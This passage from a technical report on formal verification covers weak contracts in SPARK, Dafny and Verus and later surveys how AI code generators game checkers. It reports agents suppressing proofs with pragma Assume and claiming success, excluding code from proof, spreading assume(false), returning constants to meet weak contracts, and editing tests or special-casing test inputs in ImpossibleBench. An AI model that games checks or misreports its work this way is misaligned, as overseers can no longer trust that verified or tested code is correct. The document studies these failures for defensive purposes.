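The maintainer disabled both lines, and the change reached Debian's package in September 2006. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that `RAND_add` then mixed in the length of the data but not the data itself. OpenSSL kept an estimate of the unpredictability in the pool, and `RAND_bytes` returned an error if the estimate was too low. But the altered `RAND_add` still raised the estimate for data it discarded, so this safeguard did not help.

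The only input left that varied much was the process ID, the number Linux assigns to each running program, which ranged from 1 to 32,767. On a given type of computer, Debian's key generator could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of each type and size for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The Debian Wiki counts 98,301 random streams across three processor architectures. Yilek and colleagues counted 294,912 possible keys per key size because they also allowed for differences between OpenSSL versions and for a file that may exist in the user's home directory. An attacker could generate them all in hours to days and then look up the secret key for any weak public key.

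Debian announced the fault on 13 May 2008, about 20 months after the change reached users. Weimer's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, Bello needed many prime numbers for another purpose and noticed repeats. Someone else found the bug almost a year before the announcement but did not report it, as he recounts in *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024).

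Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the fault because the output of any single process still looked random. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it. A test that generated many keys on one computer would have used a new process ID for each key, so the keys would have differed until the IDs began to repeat. Comparing keys from different computers reveals the repeats. If the process IDs were evenly spread, about 214 keys from computers of the same type would give a 50% chance of a match.

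Installing the corrected package did not repair existing keys. Yilek and colleagues surveyed more than 50,000 web servers and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 scan that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 SSH servers.

Valgrind's warnings were accurate, and the edit removed the uninitialised reads. But those reads were nearly harmless, and the edit created a much more serious hazard that Valgrind does not check for. The maintainer could have removed only line 467 and changed the callers of `RAND_add` to pass only the bytes they had read. A reader of Edge's article suggested an annotation that makes Valgrind treat a buffer as initialised. This escape hatch would have been much safer here than the edit, because it does not affect the random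 numbers.

### Whether MISRA violations predict faults

How often such edits do harm depends partly on how often a warning points to a real fault. Boogerd and Moonen (2008) measured this for MISRA C:2004 in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*. They studied a driver written by the chip maker NXP for a small card that receives television on mobile phones. It had about 91,000 lines of C, and its developers had not used a coding standard, so the violations were still in the code.

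Boogerd and Moonen ran an analyser on 214 versions of the software and tracked each violation from one version to the next. They counted a violation as a true positive if a developer changed or deleted the line in a fix for a recorded fault. Over the project's history, 17% of lines were part of such a fix, so a rule is better than picking lines at random only if more than 17% of its violations are true positives.

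The analyser found violations of 72 of the 141 rules. By the study's test, nine rules did significantly better than chance, and 29 had no true positives. Nine may be too many, because four of those rules had only two violations each, with one of the two on a corrected line. Two lines picked at random would include at least one corrected line 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²).

A second study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), applied the method to about 40 releases of a larger and more mature NXP television component. Developers changed only 17% of its files during the project, so the comparison with chance used those files. Ten of the 88 rules with violations predicted the location of faults. Three of the ten concern conversions between arithmetic types, and an architect on the project independently suspected these of causing known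 faults. He considered the other seven less harmful.

The lists from the two projects barely overlap. Boogerd and Moonen name one shared rule, 8.1, which requires function prototypes. With the first study's updated results, Rule 12.13, on the increment and decrement operators, is also on both lists.

Five rules in MISRA C:2004 correspond closely to the cases above:

| MISRA C:2004 rule | First project: violations | On corrected lines | Second project: violations | On corrected lines |
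|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1, unset variables | 15 | 27% | 38 | 0 |
| 15.3, default branch at the end of a `switch` | 13 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 16.2, recursion | None | – | 18 | 0 |
| 16.10, untested error information | About 1,000 | 3% | About 14,000 | 78 |
| 20.4, dynamic memory | 44 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

None of these rules was a significant predictor in either project. Even the 27% for unset variables is only four violations out of 15, which could be chance.

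But this is weak evidence about safety. The method can find only faults that somebody noticed and recorded within about a year, so it may miss the rare failures that rules against recursion or dynamic memory exist to prevent. It also misses many corrections that only add lines. If a developer fixes a fault by inserting a forgotten range test, no existing line changes, so no violation counts as a true positive. Both projects were also television software from one company.

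### When compliance adds more faults than it removes

Any change to a program can introduce a new fault. Suppose a program violates a rule in v places, a fraction t of those violations point to real faults, and each edit has a probability q of creating a fault. Editing every violation removes at most t × v faults and adds about q × v, so compliance leaves the program with more faults when q is greater than t.

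Boogerd and Moonen set q to 0.15, a figure from Adams's 1984 study of corrections to software products. At this value, 61 of the 72 rules in the first project fail the test. For the rule on untested error information, about 1,000 edits would remove roughly 30 faults and add 150. In the second project, they measured how often new lines later proved faulty, and only ten of the 88 rules flagged faulty lines at a significantly higher rate. They conclude that full compliance with MISRA C:2004 might have made both programs less reliable, and recommend that projects select rules that suit their own code.

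The inequality is sound, but assuming the same q for every edit is unrealistic. Adams measured corrections of faults, which usually change what a program does. A cast to `void` normally leaves the compiled program unchanged, so its q is close to zero. Replacing recursion with an explicit stack requires rewriting the algorithm, so q could easily exceed 0.15. The argument also applies mainly to old code that has already passed its tests, because a programmer who follows the rules from the start does not have to make a second round of edits.

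An edit with a q of zero can still do damage. The cast to `void` adds no fault, but it removes the message that might have led someone to the stuck valve. MISRA does not require projects to make risky edits just to comply. Bagnara and colleagues write that if complying with a guideline would reduce the quality of the code, the project should deviate from the guideline and leave the code alone.

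## Contracts too weak to prove anything useful

A team can avoid every exemption and evasive rewrite and still prove very little about its program. GNATprove checks a subprogram against its contract, so apart from run-time errors it can find only mistakes that violate the contract.

### Safe execution and correct results

The sound version of `Select_Gain`, which tests the range of the byte, has no postcondition. Suppose an engineer changes one word in its second branch:

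```ada
else
   Gain  := Safe_Gain;
   Fault := False;   --  was True
end if;
```

If the sensor sends 200, the controller gets a safe gain but no report that the sensor is broken. GNATprove still proves every check, because the table access is safe and no contract mentions `Fault`.

This proof reaches only the Silver level, the absence of run-time errors. Its obligations come from the Ada language, so engineers don't have to write them. A proof of functional correctness also shows that the results are correct for the inputs. GNATprove can attempt one only if engineers have specified the correct results in a contract.

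AdaCore shows the difference between weak and strong contracts with a package that records the highest and second-highest numbers seen so far. In one version, the contracts require only that the second number never exceeds the first. A faulty update procedure that sets both variables to the latest number would satisfy them. After 9 and then 5, it would give 5 as both the highest and the second-highest number. A later version adds a postcondition to the update procedure that states exactly which variable changes and how, which the faulty procedure would fail.

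For `Select_Gain`, a complete postcondition is short:

```ada
Post => (if Raw in Table_Index
         then not Fault and Gain = Gains (Raw)
         else Fault and Gain = Safe_Gain)
```

GNATprove reports the changed word when the code has this contract. A serious mistake can go unnoticed if no such contract covers it. For example, SSH code with a key-derivation error passed every proof.

### When "A implies B" proves nothing

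A trivial postcondition is little better than none. `Post => Gain > 0` looks like a requirement, but `Gain` has the type `Positive`, so it can never be zero or less. A subtler example is

```ada
Post => (if Fault then Gain = Safe_Gain)
```

A body that sets `Gain` to `Gains (Raw mod 16)` and `Fault` to False satisfies this contract for all 256 byte values, because `Fault` is never true. The contract therefore doesn't protect the controller from a broken sensor, although it seems to.

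A proof of A ⇒ B is vacuous if A is false in every state the proof covers. A ⇒ not B then also holds, so a checker that can prove both has shown that A is never true in those states.

For a whole contract, let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and M(x) the result of the code for input x. The verifier has to prove

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, M(x)) for every x

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify contracts by the results they allow, assuming that the code always gives the same result for the same input:

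| Contract | Definition | Example for `Select_Gain` |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Some input meets P, and every such input has exactly one allowed result | The complete postcondition above |
| Weak | Some input that meets P has more than one allowed result | `Post => Gain > 0` |
| Vacuous | No input meets P | `Pre => Raw > 255` |
| Infeasible | Some input that meets P has no allowed result | `Post => Gain < 1` |

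Some contracts are deliberately weak, such as the one for `Read_Sensor`, which allows any byte. A weak contract is a problem when it allows a result the engineers would reject.

Verified systems have had this problem too. Silva and colleagues describe a study by Fonseca and colleagues of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in the language Dafny. Its specification did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. Fonseca's team used a small patch to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still verified.

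### A precondition passed up to the main loop

A precondition can remove the index message without anyone testing the byte. When GNATprove cannot prove a check, it sometimes suggests a fix, and AdaCore lists one of these hints as "subprogram at line xxx should mention Var in a precondition". Suppose an engineer follows this advice for the original `Select_Gain` and requires `Raw` to be at most 15. GNATprove proves the body, and the message moves to the call in a procedure `Control_Step`. She adds the same precondition there:

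```ada
procedure Select_Gain (Raw : in Byte; Gain : out Positive) with
  Pre => Raw <= 15;

procedure Control_Step (Raw : in Byte) with   --  calls Select_Gain
  Pre => Raw <= 15;

procedure Main_Loop with                      --  calls Control_Step
  SPARK_Mode => Off;
```

Only the excluded main loop calls `Control_Step`, so no further message appears. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers whether the sensor can send 200. The precondition has the same effect as `pragma Assume`, but it looks like ordinary good practice, and it is if someone checks the callers.

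GNATprove checks a precondition on a main program, where execution starts, but only a subprogram without parameters can count as a main program, so `Control_Step` does not qualify. The engineer could test the byte in `Control_Step`, or the team could leave the preconditions of public procedures enabled in the delivered program, as AdaCore does in its examples with `pragma Assertion_Policy (Pre => Check)`. With those preconditions enabled, a reading of 200 raises an exception before the program reaches the table.

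A precondition can also exclude every real call. The sensor that sets its top bit sends only bytes from 128 to 143 when it works, so none of its valid readings satisfies `Raw <= 15`. GNATprove would prove `Select_Gain` safe for 16 bytes that a working sensor never sends. A search for impossible preconditions would not catch this, because 0 satisfies the precondition. GNATprove would report the call if the code that reads this sensor were in SPARK, so the mistake goes unnoticed mainly where nobody analyses the callers.

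### A postcondition copied from the code

A contract can be strong and still be wrong. Suppose the body of `Select_Gain` uses `Raw mod 16`, and the engineer writes the postcondition by copying it:

```ada
Post => Gain = Gains (Raw mod 16) and not Fault
```

Each byte now has exactly one allowed result, so the contract counts as strong in the classification by Silva and colleagues. For byte 200, that result is entry 8 with no fault. The contract contains the same mistake as the code, so GNATprove proves only that the two match.

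A postcondition copied from a function's body can still be useful. It gives callers precise information about small helper functions and helps catch later accidental changes to the body. But it gives no evidence that the original body was right. To provide that evidence, a contract must come from the requirements. For example, a sorting procedure's contract can state that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, without describing how the procedure sorts.

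### Trivially valid formulas at IBM

Engineers write vacuous properties by accident. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) described IBM's experience with model checking, which tests whether every possible behaviour of a hardware design satisfies a formula. A formula might require an acknowledgement after every request. If a mistake in the design or its simulated environment prevents any request, the formula holds and the tool reports success.

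Beer and colleagues report that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. These engineers were looking for bugs and had nothing to gain from trivially valid formulas. The 20% figure summarizes practical experience and is not a controlled count.

Later work is more cautious about what such findings mean. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

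### Changing the code to test the contract

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail. The same method works for contracts, with the verifier replacing the tests. If a changed program, called a mutant, still verifies, the contract may be too weak. Changing `Fault := True` to `Fault := False` in `Select_Gain` is an example of such a mutation.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates the method for Dafny with 40 kinds of change. In one example, a program should return every element that two arrays share. Its postcondition requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be returned. With the code that adds elements deleted, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it.

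They applied the tool to 794 real programs and examined 284 surviving mutants by hand. They found five weak specifications, on average one for every 241 lines of code. A surviving mutant does not always reveal a weak contract, since some mutations don't change what the program does.

Silva and colleagues remove this doubt by running the original and the mutant on the same input. One method in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, and its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. Their tool replaced the body with `result := 0`, and the mutant still verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

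They also test for strength directly. The verifier looks at two calls with the same input and has to prove from the contract alone that the results are equal:

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

An engineer could do this in SPARK by calling `Select_Gain` twice with the same byte and asserting that the two gains are equal and the two faults are equal. The proof fails if the postcondition is `Gain > 0`. The test would not work for an ordinary SPARK function, because GNATprove assumes that such a function returns the same result for the same inputs.

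Silva and colleagues collected evidence for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. In one benchmark, among files with a single method, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong were in fact weak. But mutation and the two-call test both accept the postcondition with `Raw mod 16`, because any change to the result violates it.

### Checking whether a premise can be true

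Smoke testing can also find impossible preconditions. Silva and colleagues apply it at the end of their two-call test and reject the contract if Dafny proves False there. They caution that the precondition may still be impossible if Dafny fails to prove False, because the prover can miss the contradiction. One real input that meets the precondition is better evidence, and an engineer can take one from a recording of the sensor.

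GNATprove's optional proof warnings cover impossible preconditions and, according to AdaCore, unreachable branches in complex Boolean expressions, typically in assertions and contracts. They may therefore reveal that the condition in `if Fault then Gain = Safe_Gain` is never true.

A precondition that the proof does not use can be another clue that a contract is too weak. In an example from Dafny (2023), a binary search requires a sorted array, but the proof that its indexes stay in bounds does not depend on the array being sorted. Binary search needs sorted data to find the right element, so if nothing in the proof depends on the sorting, the contract may not require the search to find anything.

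### Running the contract against known cases

An engineer can also test a contract on examples with known answers. A good contract accepts valid inputs and correct results, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong results. For `Select_Gain`, producing entry 8 and no fault from byte 200 is wrong, but both the postcondition `Gain > 0` and the one copied from `Raw mod 16` accept it. This method can therefore expose a copied mistake, provided the expected answers come from the data sheet and not from running the code.

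Wrong cases test a contract better if each breaks only one requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Its test cases detected 81.8% of 943 contracts that had been made slightly stronger or weaker. In one task, the cases missed the removal of the condition N > 0 because every invalid input also violated another condition that remained. For `Select_Gain`, byte 200 with the correct `Safe_Gain` but no fault would test the fault report on its own.

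### How often language models write wrong contracts

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how well AI models turn a description in English into a contract. They used 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Many of their test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. A model solved a task only if its contract gave the right answer on every case:

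| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct results | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The difference between the columns is the share of contracts whose only fault was being too permissive. For GPT-5.3-Codex this was 18.8 percentage points, or almost half of its failures. Many of the three lower-scoring models' failures were contracts that did not compile, which a verifier would reject anyway. The results date from May 2026 and cover short contest problems, so they may not apply to newer models or to control software.

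Models often wrote wrong contracts even when they could write the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong contract, and the model solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own contracts, approving 49 of 191 that had failed a test case.

Wang and colleagues studied contracts that the verifier had already accepted together with their code. The models were mostly older, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Of 7,081 accepted programs, only 42.3% also passed three further checks: a search for trivial contracts, a set of test cases, and a comparison with a reference contract. The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong, because many failed only when Verus could not prove the two contracts equivalent, and some reference contracts were faulty. There was concrete evidence against about 24% of the accepted programs,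 either a failed test case or a proof that the contract was trivial.

Only 104 of the accepted programs (1.5%) had a precondition that was always false or a postcondition that was always true. This is far below IBM's 20%, but Beer and colleagues used a broader definition that counted formulas that were trivial for a particular design. The 1.5% figure excludes postconditions such as `if Fault then Gain = Safe_Gain`, because some results would violate them.

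A higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better contracts. Wang and colleagues compared two systems for generating verified code with GPT-4o, AutoVerus and StarVerus. AutoVerus, which they had adapted to write contracts as well as proofs, passed the verifier on 77.0% of tasks, against 73.4% for StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. In a Dafny training run that rewarded verified code, the model learned to exploit weak postconditions.

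## What AI code generators have done when a checker judged their work

The most direct evidence about SPARK comes from Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet. Philipp had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, including encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging client, and checked the results with GNATprove. The agents first ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Philipp later switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

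An agent started from a task description or a published standard. It wrote tests, contracts and code, ran the tests and GNATprove, and used the error messages to fix problems. It also loaded a "skill", a file of instructions for writing code that GNATprove can prove, and updated the file after each project. Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

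By the end, GNATprove had discharged 49,280 proof obligations in about 78,000 lines of code. Of these, 5,039 were for a hash map that a person had written, and the other 44,241 were for code the agents wrote.

### A banned assumption and the exclusions that followed

One of the first projects was ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. In the first version, the agent could not get some proof obligations to pass, so it suppressed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. Philipp calls this specification gaming.

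Human reviewers caught the assumptions, and the skill now forbids using `pragma Assume` to silence a proof obligation that fails because of weak code or contracts. This stopped the agent from doing so, but it then excluded code from proof with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places.

Both edits make GNATprove's summary look better than it should. The exclusions are harder to ban because Philipp's software needs some of them for network sockets and for random numbers from the operating system. Philipp has no automatic check for them and still relies on the skill's wording and on human review. Much therefore depends on the reviewer, especially since the agents produced several of the later modules in a single, largely unattended run.

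A skill can also show an agent how to avoid assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) presents one for doubly linked lists, which are notoriously difficult to verify. It contains knowledge about these lists and a way to split up the task. An agent using it wrote strong contracts in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and relied on few unproved facts. Philipp's agent used the pragma because it could not complete the proof, and this skill addresses that problem, though only for one kind of data structure.

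Philipp's experience report does not count the bypasses or identify which of the two models produced them. It compares the agent with a human only on effort. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks for a module comparable to one the agent produced with roughly six hours of human supervision. Nobody trained the models against GNATprove during the project. The report shows that a capable agent will use these two escape hatches when a proof fails, but not how often, or whether training on GNATprove's verdicts would make it use them more.

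### Two faults that needed no bypass

Some of the agents' code was wrong even though GNATprove had proved every obligation without escape hatches. FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys, comes in several sizes. It packs a message into a table of numbers, and the size determines how many bits go in each number. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove had shown that the code was free of run-time errors, and the code passed the official test cases for the smallest size, but the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

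The other fault was the key-derivation error in the SSH code. After two computers agree on a shared secret K, each derives its encryption keys from a hash of several values. The agent swapped two of them:

| | Key derivation |
|---|---|
| SSH standard | HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id) |
| Agent's code | HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id) |

Here ‖ means one value followed by another, H is a hash of the earlier exchange, and X is a letter that identifies the key. When Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it depends on H but not on these derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed.

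If both computers had run the agent's code, the same error on both sides would not have disrupted their communication. Philipp warns of a similar problem with the tests the agents wrote, because an agent can build the same wrong assumption into the code and its tests.

These were ordinary mistakes, with no sign that the agent was trying to avoid a check. For both modules, GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors (the Silver level). For a few routines with simpler mathematics, such as the AES cipher, it also proved that the results were correct.

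### One `assume(false)` that spread to every program

In Philipp's project, a verdict from GNATprove affected the agent's next edit and perhaps the skill file. Other systems also use accepted programs to teach the generator, which can then copy a bypass that the checker accepted once.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, built such a system around Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that is now far behind the best. It translates programs from Dafny to Verus in repeated rounds:

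1. The model writes many candidate translations of each program, guided by a few earlier translations in its prompt.
2. If none of them passes Verus, a search procedure tries to repair them using the error messages.
3. A critique step discards translations that pass Verus without doing the job.
4. The surviving translations join the pool of examples for the next round.

The model's weights never change. It improves only because its prompts contain better examples.

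The critique step has three parts. A text search looks for features that make a program pass trivially, such as `assume(false)`. The language model compares each translation with the original program. It also tries to satisfy the new contract with trivial code, such as returning an empty array. If the trivial code passes, the contract is too weak.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed the critique step to test whether it mattered, then ran the system on 100 programs. The model learned to write `assume(false)`, which lets Verus prove anything, and this was the main reason it appeared to translate a large fraction of them. At first the statement was in only one program, but that program became an example for later rounds. Soon the model used it in every program, while the number of correct translations levelled off.

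Llama had probably seen `assume(false)` in its training data, because human developers write it temporarily to debug proofs. After the statement was blocked, the model turned to trivial contracts and a rarer debugging feature that permits infinite loops.

This was a small test with one older model, but no weights changed, so the same thing could happen to a team that never trains a model. A company that keeps a library of accepted SPARK code and shows samples to its coding agent has the same loop, unless someone checks the samples for unjustified assumptions.

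### How quickly a rare bypass can take over

A simple calculation illustrates the effect. It is not fitted to AlphaVerus or any other real system. Suppose that a bypass always passes the checker, that an honest attempt passes with probability s, and that the next generator imitates whatever passed. If b is the share of attempts that are bypasses, the share in the next round is

b′ = b / (b + (1 − b) × s)

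The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of bypasses for each honest attempt:

b′ / (1 − b′) = (1 / s) × b / (1 − b)

Each round divides the odds of a bypass by s, the fraction of honest attempts that pass. If s is 5%, the odds grow twentyfold in one round.

Suppose that 1% of attempts are bypasses at the start, and that the generator also gets better at honest work, so that s doubles each round:

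| Round | Honest attempts that pass (s) | Bypasses among all attempts | All attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 25% | 8% |
| 3 | 20% | 67% | 74% | 7% |
| 4 | 40% | 91% | 95% | 4% |

The pass rate rises from 6% to 95%, but the share of attempts that solve the task honestly ends slightly lower than it began. This is because the generator now rarely attempts an honest solution, even though it has become eight times better at producing one.

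*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this divergence mathematically for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. If a model produces more and more errors that the verifier accepts, its average reward can rise while it gets worse at the real task. The paper's proposed correction requires someone to audit some of the answers for correctness.

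Starting with fewer bypasses only delays the result. If one attempt in 10,000 is a bypass and s stays at 5%, bypasses make up 94% of attempts after four rounds. But a generator that never produces a bypass has none to imitate.

The calculation can also include a filter that catches a fraction d of the bypasses. Each round then multiplies the odds by (1 − d) / s, so bypasses become rarer only if d is greater than 1 − s. The filter has to catch more than 95% of bypasses when s is 5%, but only more than 50% when s is 50%. A filter that makes bypasses rarer on easy tasks can therefore let them become more common on hard ones, even if it catches the same fraction of them.

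The table should not be taken as a forecast of how quickly bypasses spread in real systems. A bypass can fail because of a syntax error, training usually shifts a model's behaviour in small steps, and a system that keeps only one accepted program per task follows a different formula. Their share still grows in any system that copies what passed, as long as bypasses pass more often than honest attempts.

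### Returning zero to satisfy a weak contract

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), used Dafny's verdicts to train the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model received programming tasks with contracts already written and had to supply the code. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back 265 for validation.

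A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Tan expected some cheating and checked for it, giving 0 to any program that changed the contract or used an escape hatch such as `assume false`.

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. A program scored 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Almost no programs verified at the start, but at the peak between 53% and 58% did. The lower figure assumes that all the other programs compiled, and the higher one that none did.

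Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the system had logged throughout training. The only postcondition for one task, Cowbell Packing, was that the result be at least 0. The model's whole solution was one line that set the result to 0.

This program gives the same answer for every input, but Dafny correctly verified it because the contract is as weak as `Gain > 0` is for the table of gains. The code contains no escape hatch and does not change the contract, so Tan's check for cheating had nothing to detect.

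In another task, the contract defined a function that computes the remaining area of a farm, ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal that function's output. The model's program called the function. Tan counts this as exploiting a leaked solution, which is a fair complaint about a training exercise because the model learns nothing about solving the problem. But the program returns the right area for every valid input and would be good code in real software, whereas the earlier answer, the constant 0, would be dangerous.

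The five tasks show how the model could earn rewards without solving a problem, but we can't tell from them how much of the increase to 0.581 came from weak contracts.

### Cleaner tasks and a penalty for bypasses

Tan responded by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider benchmark on difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it revealed. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, removing 71% of those from APPS, the source of the first run's tasks, but only 42% of the others.

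In a new run on the filtered tasks, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan takes this as a sign that the reward now reflected real ability more closely. That is plausible, but the filter also removed easy tasks, the new tasks came from more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 therefore does not measure how much of the first model's reward came from weak contracts.

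A later run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which could try each task up to four times and read Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of held-back tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. In this run, a program that changed the contract or bypassed verification earned a reward of −0.5 instead of 0.

The difference between 0 and −0.5 matters because of how the training works. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and gives each one an "advantage":

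advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As a simplified example, suppose a group has four attempts. Three do not compile and earn 0, and the fourth is a bypass:

| Reward for the bypass | Its advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody detects it) | +1.73 | Bypasses become more likely |
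| 0 | None, because all four rewards are equal | The algorithm discards the group |
| −0.5 | −1.73 | Bypasses become less likely |

If a bypass gets a reward of 0, it scores no worse than code that does not compile, so training would do little to discourage bypasses on tasks where the model almost always fails. A negative reward fixes this, but only for bypasses that the check detects. Returning 0 for Cowbell Packing would still have received the full reward, so Tan also needed the filter.

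### A model that lists the answers instead of finding a rule

These examples do not make clear whether training causes the behaviour or merely reveals it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, but they used logic puzzles rather than code for safety-critical systems.

In each puzzle, the model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every train. A model can pass without finding any rule if it just lists the eastbound trains by name, as in "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east".

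Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming all the trains and cars and retesting the same answer, which fails if it is a list of names but still works if it is a rule about red cars.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model with the same method, changing only the verifier that supplied the reward. A gap between the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles opened partway through training and kept growing when the verifier used the original names, but stayed near zero when it used the renamed puzzles. The weaker verifier therefore caused the cheating in this experiment.

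Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. Those trained with rewards from automatic verifiers, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, used the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. This comparison is weaker, because the models differ in many other ways. The pattern within the results is more informative:

- Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.
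- GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

The first pattern fits the selection arithmetic, since a bypass helps most where honest attempts rarely succeed. The second suggests that more reasoning time does not make a model less likely to take a shortcut, and may help it find one.

Some shortcuts were disguised as rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Since every car belongs to one train, this is just a list of eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues worry that training may encourage models to conceal such tricks. A simpler explanation is that the task asks for a rule, so the model wrote its list as one. Either way, a reviewer skimming the answer could easily mistake it for a real rule.

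### Tests that no honest program can pass

Many coding agents work with tests and no prover. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often these agents cheat when they cannot pass the tests honestly. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, then changes the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so any program that passes must violate its description. For example, the task may be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime.

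The wording of the instructions sometimes made a huge difference. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to bend the code to fit the tests:

| Model | Tasks based on | Cheating with looser instructions | With the strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
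| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |

The drop from 92% to 1% does not generalise. With the same wording, o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks, and similar wording barely reduced cheating on the larger SWE-bench projects. All of these models date from 2025, so current models may cheat at quite different rates.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time even when the instructions didn't tell them to pass all tests and asked only for code that matched the description. The loosest instructions did tell the model to pass all tests, so cheating under those could be seen as partly doing as it was told.

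The strictest wording also gives the model an acceptable way to stop without passing. Philipp's ban on `pragma Assume` ruled out one workaround, but the agent still had to get GNATprove to accept the code. Telling the agent to leave a check unproved and explain why might have worked better, although nobody has tested this in SPARK.

The models cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, despite explicit instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's inputs and returned the outputs needed to pass. Some redefined the equality operator so that every comparison was true, and others counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. Making the test files read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks.

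Code that recognises test inputs is a particular concern for the sensor example. Suppose the only test of the fault branch in `Select_Gain` sends the byte 200. A generator could pass it with code that reports a fault only for 200. A reading of 201 would then select a meaningless gain. GNATprove would reject this code if the procedure had the complete postcondition, because a proof has to cover all 256 byte values.

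### Lean proofs that the kernel never checked

All the bypasses so far work with a checker that behaves as designed. In at least one case, a trained model's output also benefited from a bug in the checker. Lean is a proof assistant whose small central program, the kernel, checks every finished proof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren et al., 2025) introduced a family of models that learned to write Lean proofs partly through reinforcement learning.

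Lean's `apply?` command searches for a theorem that might help with the current step of a proof. People use it while working on a proof, but it should not remain in the finished version because it closes the step with a placeholder instead of an argument. Lean normally warns about the placeholder.

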